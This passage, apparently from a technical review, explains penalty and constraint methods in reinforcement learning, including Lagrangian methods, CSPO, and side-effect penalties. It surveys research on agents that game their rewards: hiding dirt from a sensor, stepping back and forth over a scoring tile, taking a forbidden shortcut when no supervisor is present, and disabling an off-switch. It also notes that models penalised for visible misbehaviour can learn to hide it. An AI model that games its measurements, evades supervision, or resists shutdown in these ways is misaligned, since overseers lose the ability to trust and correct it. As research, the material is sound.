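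In training, the multipliers circle around 1. Suppose the agent updates them every ten steps with η = 0.5, starting from λ₁ = 0.95 and λ₂ = 1.03. The best response is to stay in R2 for all ten steps. Time in R2 exceeds its target by two thirds, so λ₂ falls by 0.33 to 0.70. Time in R1 is a third short, so λ₁ rises by 0.17 to 1.12. The agent then crosses to R1 and stays there. Ignoring the step it spends crossing, λ₁ falls to about 0.78 and λ₂ rises to about 0.86. Both are below 1, so the agent goes back to visiting R0 every other step.

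Over a long period, these phases average out to a third of the time in each place, but each phase on its own breaks at least one requirement. A designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy therefore ends up with one of the failing policies in the table.

Another problem with the usual methods is that they adjust the policy gradually and have to relearn it whenever the best response changes. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' test of one such method, the multiplier λ₁ passed 1 at around run 382,000, but the policy did not switch until around run 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

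Damping can stop the circling in some problems. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below a limit. Every fixed weight except 1 sends x to one end of the range, and at 1 the two ends tie. The solution lies between them, and the plain multiplier update does not settle there. When they made the multiplier depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated violation, the update reached the solution at all eight limits they tried. The damping has to be strong enough, so the designer has another number to tune.

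### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by letting the multipliers keep changing and training the agent to respond to them. During training, they sample many multiplier values and show them to the agent along with the state of its environment. The agent learns a single policy that gives the best response to any multipliers it might see. In use, it starts with multipliers of zero and updates them as it acts, without having to relearn anything when they change.

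The multipliers now record past shortfalls. As long as λ₁ stays above zero, it is proportional to the total shortfall of time in R1 so far. A large shortfall makes R1 attractive, so the agent goes there and reduces the shortfall. If λ₁ stays bounded, so does the total shortfall, which means the average shortfall per step shrinks to zero and the requirement holds in the long run.

Their theorem makes this precise under three assumptions:

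- Some policy meets every requirement with room to spare. The monitoring task qualifies, because an agent could spend 45% of its time in each region and 10% at R0.
- The gap between the reward for each requirement and its target is never larger than some number B.
- The average the agent measures in each block of steps is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. A more technical version of the theorem replaces this with a suitable choice of block length.

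The agent must also respond to each set of multipliers with an optimal policy for those multipliers, though a trained neural network may only approximate one. Under these conditions, the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. Its average task reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, so a smaller step size gives a tighter guarantee.

In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. This repair requires the agent to keep measuring how well it meets the requirements and updating its multipliers after deployment. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the agent may fall well short of the requirements for part of the time.

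### When a finite penalty is enough

The fixed penalties above apply to all cost, including cost within the limit. A designer can instead penalise only the excess. Suppose an agent chooses a speed x, earns x in task reward and must not go faster than 1. The form of the penalty changes the best speed:

- With a penalty of λx, the agent goes as fast as it can if λ is below 1 and stands still if λ is above 1.
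- With a penalty of λ × max(0, x − 1), any λ above 1 makes the best speed exactly 1. This is called an exact penalty, because a finite weight reproduces the constraint.
- With a penalty of λ × max(0, x − 1)², the best speed is 1 + 1/(2λ). That is 1.1 at λ = 5 and 1.01 at λ = 50, and it only reaches 1 as λ grows without bound. Close to the limit, the square of the excess is always smaller than the gain from going slightly faster.

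Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO* that smooth penalties, such as the squared one, typically need an infinite weight to be exact. A finite weight can be exact only for certain penalties with a kink at the limit, and only under further conditions. The weight must also exceed a threshold that depends on how much the agent gains by exceeding the limit. Ni and colleagues' bound in the previous section gives a sufficient penalty, but only for systems without randomness.

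*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large the weight λ must be when outcomes are random. The agent tracks its total cost so far in each run. It loses λ times the whole total if that total goes over the limit, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose an agent can earn a return of at most 100 if it ignores the limit and 80 if it never exceeds it. Breaking the limit can gain at most 20 on average. If the limit is 10, each run that exceeds it loses more than 10λ. A policy that exceeds it in 5% of runs loses more than 0.5λ on average, so at λ = 40 or above it scores worse than the best policy that always complies. By the same argument, keeping violations to 1% of runs requires a λ of at least 200, and keeping them to 0.1% requires 2,000. If no run may exceed the limit, this argument gives no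 finite weight that is large enough. A finite weight could still be enough in a particular environment, but the designer would have to know how small the probability of a violation can get under a policy that earns more by breaking the limit.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that a finite weight can guarantee that the agent stays within a limit on average cost. Their formula gives such a weight only if no policy can use up the full allowance in every run. The resulting policy may be more cautious than the limit requires.

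### From Reward Constrained Policy Optimization to CSPO

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced an early multiplier method for neural-network agents. At every step the agent receives the task reward minus the cost times a multiplier, λ. One network learns the policy and another, the critic, learns to predict the penalised return. The critic is updated fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest, so the agent can adapt to each value of λ before λ changes much.

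Tessler and colleagues prove that this process converges to a policy within the limit. The proof assumes that an agent trying only to reduce its discounted cost could never get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit. It does not show that the final policy is the best one available.

They tested the method on six simulated robots, limiting average motor torque to 25% to make the motors last longer. They also trained robots with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table compares the adaptive method with whichever fixed weight earned the most reward while meeting the limit.

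| Robot | Adaptive λ: torque | Adaptive λ: return | Best compliant fixed λ | Its torque | Its return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 72.7 | 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 |
| Walker | 25.2% | 591.6 | 0 | 24.6% | 3,364.1 |
| Hopper | 26.0% | 1,138.5 | 0.1 | 15.7% | 865.9 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | None | – | – |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,031.5 | 0.1 | 16.6% | 1,012.2 |

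The adaptive method found useful policies for the Swimmer and the Humanoid, where the fixed weights did badly. But it finished slightly over the limit on three of the six robots, and on the Walker it earned less than a fifth of the reward earned with no penalty. The fixed weights were also at least a thousandfold apart, so a finer search might have found better ones.

CSPO, which stands for Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, tries to correct the delay in the multiplier's response. When the agent exceeds the limit, λ may take many updates to become large enough, and by the time the agent complies λ may be too large. CSPO therefore adds a temporary amount to the multiplier for as long as the agent is over the limit:

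effective λ = λ + α × excess cost / (sensitivity)²

The sensitivity is how steeply the cost changes as training alters the policy, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With an excess of 10 and α = 0.3, the extra weight is 0.75 at a sensitivity of 2 but only 0.03 at a sensitivity of 10. When the cost changes steeply, a small extra weight is enough, and a large one would overshoot. The extra weight falls to zero once the agent satisfies the constraint, so it does not alter the solutions of the constrained problem.

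Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return of any method that met the limit. On PointGoal, one of these four, it had a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while PPO-Lag, a standard method with a plain multiplier, had a return of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. On HalfCheetah, however, FOCOPS had a higher return than CSPO (about 2,871 versus about 2,008) while also staying within the limit. The uncertainty ranges overlap on several tasks, including PointGoal.

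The improvement in recovery time was clearer. After a violation on PointGoal, CSPO took about 3 epochs of training to return below the limit, compared with 7 for PPO-Lag. On Hopper it took about 2 epochs, compared with 21. APPO, which adds a squared penalty to the multiplier, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks. Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. On PointButton, CSPO averaged 104 violations and PPO-Lag averaged 83.

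An epoch in these experiments is 20,000 steps, so even a quick recovery involves tens of thousands of steps over the limit. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it could be dangerous or expensive on a real machine. The results come only from simulated robots, and a later section describes a Lagrangian method that failed in language-model training.

### What a limit leaves open

Most of these methods limit the average cost, which allows rare disasters. If 99 runs have a cost of zero and one has a cost of 2,500, the average is 25, which meets the limit in the CSPO experiments. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020), Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, who work on chemical processes, consider average limits inadequate for most engineering problems because safety constraints there must hold with high probability.

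One alternative to a fixed penalty weight is a chance constraint, which requires every safety condition to hold throughout a run with at least a chosen probability. To meet it, developers simulate many runs, count how many comply, and tighten the limits used in training until a conservative estimate of the true proportion of compliant runs reaches the target. This requires a model of the process good enough to simulate its random disturbances.

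A chance constraint limits how often violations happen but not how bad they are. A rule that at most 5% of runs may exceed 25 would still allow the run that costs 2,500. Jiang and colleagues also consider limiting the average excess. In this example the average excess is 24.75 per run, so a limit of 1 would be violated. Their strictest version allows no run to exceed the threshold. An electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out needs this kind of rule, because surplus charge on other trips does not make up for running out on one.

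Someone still has to choose the limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better choice for preferences or where no clear threshold exists. For firm requirements, they argue that a stated limit makes the designer more accountable, because anyone can check whether a system meets it and relaxing it is a visible change, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. They acknowledge that a system can meet its limit on the training data and break it in use, although a fixed penalty has the same weakness. A designer who wants safety to come before any amount of task reward can rank the two instead, as a later section explains.

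A limit also applies only to the cost that the designer measures. The cleaning agent that laid a rug over the dirt could satisfy any limit on dirty-looking cells the same way. An adaptive multiplier can strengthen its incentive to cover the dirt, because λ keeps rising until the measured cost falls to the limit.

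## How a penalty is bypassed

A designer can only penalise what the training program measures, such as a sensor reading, a count of forbidden actions or an estimate of how much the agent has changed its surroundings. If the agent loses less reward by hiding a harm from that measurement than by removing the harm, training favours hiding it.

Suppose a cleaning robot can remove some dirt in six steps or hide it in one. Each step reduces its task reward by 0.1 points, and either method lowers the sensor's reading by 1, which reduces the penalty by λ points. Removing the dirt gains λ − 0.6 points, and hiding it gains λ − 0.1. If λ is below 0.1, the robot scores highest by leaving the dirt alone. If λ is above 0.1, it scores highest by hiding the dirt, because hiding gains 0.5 points more than removing however large λ is.

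A larger λ can make removing the dirt score higher than hiding it if the sensor still detects part of the hidden dirt. If hiding lowers the reading by only 0.8, it gains 0.8λ − 0.1, and removing the dirt scores higher once λ exceeds 2.5. The less of the hidden dirt the sensor detects, the larger λ has to be.

Learning agents find similar ways around simulated taxes, as a later section explains. Researchers have also found that penalising signs of misbehaviour in a language model's visible reasoning can lead the model to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

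### Two ways to fool a dirt sensor

The cleaning agent that lays a rug over dirt has a second exploit. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Hilda Osei gives true reward only for dirt that the agent delivers to the disposal bin, but the sensor's score rises as soon as the agent vacuums up a unit of dirt. The agent can then carry that unit until the episode ends. It can hold only one unit, so this works once per episode.

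Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered any dirt it stood on, and the other took dirt to the bin. Their average sensor scores were 24.0 and 23.9 out of 24, but the first policy delivered nothing and the second delivered an average of 3.6 of the four units.

Osei then trained an agent on the changes in the sensor's score, plus a shaping term of the kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. After 500 episodes, its final policy covered two units and delivered none. For a second agent, Osei also subtracted λ × cost, with λ fixed at 2 instead of adjusted like a Lagrange multiplier. The cost has two parts:

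- 1 each time the agent covers dirt
- 1 on the last step if the agent is still carrying dirt

Over any episode, this cost satisfies an exact identity:

proxy = true + cost

Here "proxy" is the total rise in the sensor's score and "true" is the number of units delivered. The identity holds because it holds for each unit of dirt separately:

| What happens to the unit | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
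| The agent delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cost therefore equals the sensor's score minus the true reward, and the designer can calculate it without giving the agent any information about deliveries. If a rule kept the cost at or below a limit K, the number of units delivered in each episode would be at least the sensor's score minus K. A penalty of 2 only discourages the exploits. Osei did not train an agent under such a rule.

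The penalised agent delivered two of the four units and covered none. Its sensor score rose by 3 and its cost was 1. Since it covered nothing, that cost must come from a unit it was still carrying at the end. The paper describes the final policy as free of both exploits, but the second one appears in its own figures.

Discounting may partly explain this. Vacuuming up dirt raises the score by 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 is applied only on the last step. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 14 or more steps away is discounted to less than 1. A λ large enough to deter covering can therefore be too small to deter carrying. Osei attributes the unfinished cleaning to the agent moving back and forth near the edge of the grid, which may also be a cause.

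Osei's figures for the unpenalised agent are also slightly inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells and this agent reportedly finished with 23, but the paper records a rise of 2 rather than 3. Either the agent finished with 22 or it too was carrying a unit, and the identity holds in both cases.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Half of every training batch for the penalised agent came from 20 recorded episodes of honest delivery, because random exploration finds the rug much more easily than the trip to the bin. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the unpenalised level. Osei did not report testing the demonstrations without the penalty. Both agents also trained on a single layout, so the results do not show whether the fix would work on another layout.

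### When the cost misses an exploit

The guarantee depends on Osei having known both exploits when writing the cost. Suppose the cost covered only the rug. An agent that picked up one unit and held it until the end would have a proxy of 1 and a cost of 0. With K = 0, the guaranteed minimum would be one delivery, but the agent would make none. If the cost covered only carrying, the agent could lay rugs over all four units with a cost of 0. The guaranteed minimum would then be four deliveries, and the agent would again make none.

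With any exploits left out of the cost, the identity becomes

true = proxy − cost − gains from exploits the cost omits

A designer who does not know about an exploit cannot calculate the last term. Small changes to the environment can also increase it. If the agent could carry three units at once, the penalty of 1 for finishing with dirt on board would cover only one of them. Osei acknowledges that the identity depends on each unit having only one possible fate and may not hold elsewhere.

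### Penalising change in general

Some researchers penalise the agent for changing its surroundings more than the task requires, so that they don't have to list harms one by one. They define change broadly enough to include harms the designer never thought of.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two choices. One is the baseline, an alternative state of the world to compare with the actual one. The other is a measure of the difference between the two. At each step the agent receives

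task reward − λ × difference(actual state, baseline state)

A good penalty weight λ should make an agent walk around a vase to avoid breaking it, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but still let it break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

The simplest measure is based on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. The reachability of state y from state x, R(x; y), is the highest expected value of γ_r^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to reach y and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent cannot reach y, R is 0. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(actual; baseline).

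This penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so further damage adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a test from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small environments for studying unsafe behaviour. The agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where the box stays stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to a spot from which it can be moved back. Even then, the agent cannot restore the exact starting state, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both routes incur the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

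Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states:

difference = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. Wedging the box in the corner makes more states unreachable, so it now receives a larger penalty than the recoverable push. In the experiments, this penalty led the agent to take the safe path.

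The penalty still grows more slowly as damage accumulates. Suppose a room contains ten vases, each combination of intact and broken vases counts equally, and γ_r is 1. Breaking the first vase makes half of the combinations permanently unreachable, so the difference is 0.5. Breaking the second raises it to 0.75, and breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001. An agent that has already broken several vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could reduce this problem if the designer knew which states mattered.

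Attainable utility preservation measures something broader than which states the agent can reach. Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), and Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, develops it further. The designer supplies several auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. Write Q_i(s, a) for the highest return the agent could expect under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and Q_i(s, ∅) for the same quantity after doing nothing for one step. The agent receives

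task reward − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose the agent could earn 10, 20 and 30 points under three auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, and 10, 14 and 33 after some action. The absolute changes add up to 9, which is 15% of the do-nothing total of 60. At λ = 0.67, the value Turner used in the first experiments, the penalty for the action is about 0.1 points.

The reasoning is that spilled paint or broken equipment hampers many different goals, probably including those the designer failed to specify. The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe those goals. In Turner's version of the box test, each auxiliary reward assigned random numbers to states, and five such rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

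The formula penalises increases in ability as well as decreases. An agent that is about to be switched off can pursue every auxiliary goal better if it disables the switch than if it does nothing, so a penalty on decreases alone would be zero. Counting increases discourages the agent from disabling the switch, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it also discourages useful changes.

### How the baseline creates new exploits

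The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. It works when only the agent is changing things, but when people or other processes are too, the agent can reduce its penalty by obstructing them.

Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only needs to reach a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt adds no steps. Once the customer eats the sushi, many of the original states can no longer be reached. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured from the starting state therefore took the dish away. They scored 0 on a scale from 0 for this behaviour to 1 for the best possible, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

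An inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, removes the reason to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in that case too. But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own work. In another test, the agent gets 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation and incurs a penalty at every step.

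Suppose the penalty for the deviation is 2 points a step and 18 steps remain after the rescue. An agent that leaves the vase safe scores 50 − 36 = 14 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt, it keeps the 50 points and avoids most of the 36-point penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting and found that agents did it under most of the penalties they tested. One version of relative reachability avoided it by penalising only irreversible changes, since taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

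A third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, compares the actual state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. The penalty then applies once to each effect, and the agent cannot cancel it later. However, the agent can avoid the penalty by delaying the harm. If it puts a vase on the belt, the vase is at first intact in both states. When the vase breaks a few steps later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that last step, so there is no penalty. An agent that wants a vase out of its way could therefore send it down the belt instead of knocking it over.

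To catch delayed harm, the training program can simulate a period of inaction from both states and compare the results. Turner's agents compared the two simulations at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after that. Krakovna and colleagues combine all later times, with a discount for distant ones. Both approaches require a model that predicts the environment, which is hard to obtain outside small simulations.

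The omission can make the penalty much smaller. In one of Turner's tests, an episode ends unless the agent disables an off-switch within its first two steps. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the simple formula gives almost no difference between disabling the switch and doing nothing on the first step. With a single auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on and a discount factor of 0.996, the formula gives an unscaled penalty of 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown gives 250.

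Turner tested these design choices one at a time in five small grids. "Yes" in the table means the agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Version | Crate stays out of corner | Person unharmed | Off-switch left alone | Vase stays rescued | Pallet not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No simulated inaction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
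| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The two tests on the right are especially useful because an agent with no penalty passes both, so a badly designed penalty caused the failures there. The full method's perfect score is weaker evidence, since each grid tests one side effect that researchers already knew about, and the agent had a perfect model of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues' results also depend on choosing λ separately for each penalty and grid, using a hidden score of true performance that a designer would not normally have.

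Even stepwise inaction is known to miss some side effects. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment would crash the car and spill the coffee in it. Because the coffee spills in this baseline, the agent receives no penalty for spilling it while driving. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is difficult to define for every task.

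### Side effects in SafeLife

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so calculating it exactly is impractical outside small grids. Attainable utility preservation needs only an estimate for each auxiliary reward. Turner tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells do not affect the reward, but the agent can destroy patterns of them just by moving nearby.

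The side-effect score measures how far the final pattern of green cells is from the one that would have developed without the agent. Neither the task reward nor the penalty uses this score. Turner generated a single auxiliary reward by training a neural network to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number. The agent first learned for a million steps to estimate how well it could pursue that reward. It then trained on the task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

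The table compares this agent with one that trained on the task reward alone, using the standard training method PPO.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

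Turner suggests that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain how reward could rise while side effects fell. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In separate runs on the easy task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the table. Turner also tested the agents in the environments they had trained in.

A cruder method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. It prevented more side effects than Turner's method when the task was to remove red cells or to create grey cells among more green ones, although it earned less reward. Where yellow cells appeared at random, this agent usually earned nothing and wandered around the grid. Comparing cells with their starting values works well when little else is changing, but the random yellow cells kept changing the grid.

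The weight λ mattered here too. The agent became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. Turner expected more auxiliary rewards to reduce side effects, as they had in the small grids, but four or eight worked worse than one. Turner could not explain why a single reward did so well.

Turner also tested whether the penalty preserved the ability to pursue other goals, by replacing the original task after ten steps with one of 1,000 random rewards and calculating how well each agent could do from there. The penalised agent did better than an unpenalised one on 78% of the rewards in the crate grid, but on only 49% in the grid with a person to avoid. Although the penalised agent avoided the person, this gave it almost no advantage on random goals. A designer who cares about the person therefore cannot assume that an average over random goals will give much weight to harm to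 the person.

### When reward keeps accumulating

A side-effect penalty can also be outweighed by reward, as the one-off penalty for breaking the barrier was in the example from an earlier section. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for an irreversible change only once, however long the resulting reward continues.

Turner ran into this problem when changing the small grids so that an episode continued after the agent reached its goal. The agent could then earn 1 point for every step it stayed there, with no further penalty for how it had arrived. Turner corrected for this by multiplying the task reward by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.996, earning 1 point per step forever has a discounted value of 250, which the correction reduces to 1.

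This limits the total reward, but the total still depends on episode length. At the same discount factor, the corrected reward totals at most 0.08 over 20 steps and 0.55 over 200. Lengthening the episode from 20 to 200 steps therefore makes the maximum task reward about seven times larger relative to a one-off penalty, which is a reason to check λ again.

Turner also derives a value for λ from a simple model of how people correct their mistakes. Suppose the designer has probability p of telling the agent the true reward at each step. Until then, the best policy balances the expected task reward against lost ability to pursue the possible true rewards, with λ = p/(1 − p). If p is 0.01, λ is about 0.01, and if p is 0.5, λ is 1. (Turner writes that λ grows without limit as p approaches 0, but under this formula λ approaches 0.) In the model, the agent also gets credit for increasing its abilities,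 which attainable utility preservation penalises, so the model only partly justifies the method.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during use with conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that control how often errors occur. It also replaces the estimates of attainable return with any scoring function the designer chooses. The paper derives a guarantee, valid with a finite amount of data, on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adjusting λ this way requires detecting undesirable outcomes when they happen. If an agent can hide them, as the cleaning agent hides dirt, the guarantee covers only the outcomes that remain visible.

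### Language agents in the AI Safety Gridworlds

Language model agents can cause irreversible side effects in ordinary office work. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) turns the box test into a database migration, where an agent can alter the database's structure or irreversibly replace it.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts the original grids to text and tests language models on them. Several of the grids have an observed reward, which training can use, and a hidden reward that reflects what the designer wants. In two of these grids, the agent can bypass the measurement. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, but the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent should water plants but can use a bucket to make them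 all look watered.

Without any training on these grids, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of observed reward and 13.4 of hidden reward in Absent Supervisor, and 13.3 and 3.4 on the tomato grid. These gaps are hard to interpret because the models may have lacked information about the penalty. The prompts did not describe the rewards, and the models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

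The training experiments give clearer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. Before training, the models scored badly on both observed and hidden reward. Afterwards, the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 on observed reward and 25 on hidden reward in Absent Supervisor. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The two largest models learned to step back and forth over one tile, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, when the best possible hidden reward is close to 50.

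Çağatan and Zhao tried several standard mitigations:

- Increasing the size of the model narrowed the gap in Absent Supervisor but did not close it, and it did not stop the back-and-forth movement in Boat Race.
- Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes made no difference in Absent Supervisor.
- Prompting the model to consider unexplored areas, and to question the obvious move, delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.
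- Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- A small bonus for more varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

They conclude that the models failed to explore. A model that can already read the grid goes straight to the nearest reward. It never tries the safe behaviour, so training cannot reinforce it.

That explanation seems incomplete for these two grids. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward when the supervisor is absent, so a model that explored both routes thoroughly would still learn to take it. In Boat Race, the paper's results suggest that completing laps and stepping back and forth earn nearly the same observed reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model tested without training, completed laps and earned 48.4 points of hidden reward but 24.1 of observed reward. The smaller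 models earned about 22 points of observed reward by stepping back and forth. Better exploration could have shown them how to complete laps, but they would have gained little observed reward by doing so.

None of the mitigations in the list changed what the observed reward measured, and Çağatan and Zhao did not test a side-effect penalty. They told an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its goal in Boat Race was to complete laps, and its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. This was still less than half of what the Thinking version achieved without being told the goal.

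## Penalties for defection in social dilemmas

When several agents learn together, how much each one gains by misbehaving depends on what the others do. A fixed penalty can therefore deter an agent in one situation and fail to deter it in another.

### A fine in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

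*Fairness over Equality* (2026) separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, which is worth 2 points here. Fear is the wish to avoid being exploited by a defector, which is worth 1 point.

Suppose the designer subtracts a fine from an agent's reward each time the agent defects. In the terms used earlier, each defection has a cost of 1 and the fine is the penalty weight λ.

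| A player's situation | No fine | Fine of 1.5 | Fine of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, other cooperates | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperates, other cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects, other defects | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Cooperates, other defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fine above 2 exceeds both gains from defecting, so each player does best to cooperate whatever the other does. A fine below 1 is smaller than either gain, so both players still defect and also pay the fine.

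A fine between 1 and 2 removes the fear but not the greed. With a fine of 1.5, a player does better to defect against a cooperator (3.5 instead of 3) but to cooperate with a defector (0 instead of −0.5). This order of payoffs defines the snowdrift game in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the game has two stable outcomes, each with one player defecting and the other cooperating.

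In another equilibrium, each player cooperates half the time. Against such a player, cooperating earns 3 or 0 with equal probability and defecting earns 3.5 or −0.5, so both average 1.5. For other fines in this range, the probability of cooperating in this equilibrium is the fine minus 1, so a fine of 1.8 gives 80% cooperation.

This balance is fragile if the two agents learn separate policies. If one cooperates slightly more than half the time, the other does better by always defecting, and then the first does better by always cooperating. Training could therefore end with one agent exploiting the other, although both face the same fine. The average cooperation rate would not show this, because it is 50% in both cases.

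As in the barrier example, a penalty that the training program applies only half the time must be twice as large, so the fine here would have to exceed 4. A fine of 3 would work with perfect detection, but with 50% detection its expected value is 1.5, which produces the snowdrift game.

*Fairness over Equality* concerns dilemmas in which the players' payoffs differ. This creates another problem for a uniform fine, which may deter one player but not the other. Suppose the second player's payoffs are twice the first player's, at 10, 6, 2 and 0. Deterring the second player takes a fine above 4. With a fine of 3, the first player always cooperates, but the second earns 7 by defecting and only 6 by cooperating.

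### Cleanup and Harvest

A designer who wants to penalize defection needs a rule for what counts as defecting. The prisoner's dilemma labels one action as defection, but in most environments an agent takes hundreds of small actions, none of them labelled. Researchers often study this harder case in two grid games, Cleanup and Harvest, where agents move around collecting apples worth 1 point each.

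Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used groups of five agents in both games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. Waste keeps appearing in the river, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow. Each episode starts with the river in that state. An agent earns nothing for cleaning the river, while the agents in the field eat the apples that result.

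In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an apple has a 5% chance of regrowing in an empty spot if at least three apples are nearby, 2% with two, and 0.5% with one. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch earns 1 point and destroys the patch for everyone.

A simple penalty for defection would be hard to specify in either game. In Cleanup, an agent in the apple field may be free riding or may have just finished its share of the cleaning. In Harvest, picking an apple is harmless unless the patch is nearly empty, when it can stop the apples from growing back.

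The incentive to defect also changes with the number of cooperators. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures what an agent earns by cooperating or defecting for each number of cooperating partners. In its version of Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. When enough agents already cooperate, another agent earns more by defecting, so the motive to defect is mainly greed. In an open version of Harvest, a single defector sharply reduces what the others earn, and agents do better to defect once some of the others have, so the motive is mainly fear.

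### Penalising inequality

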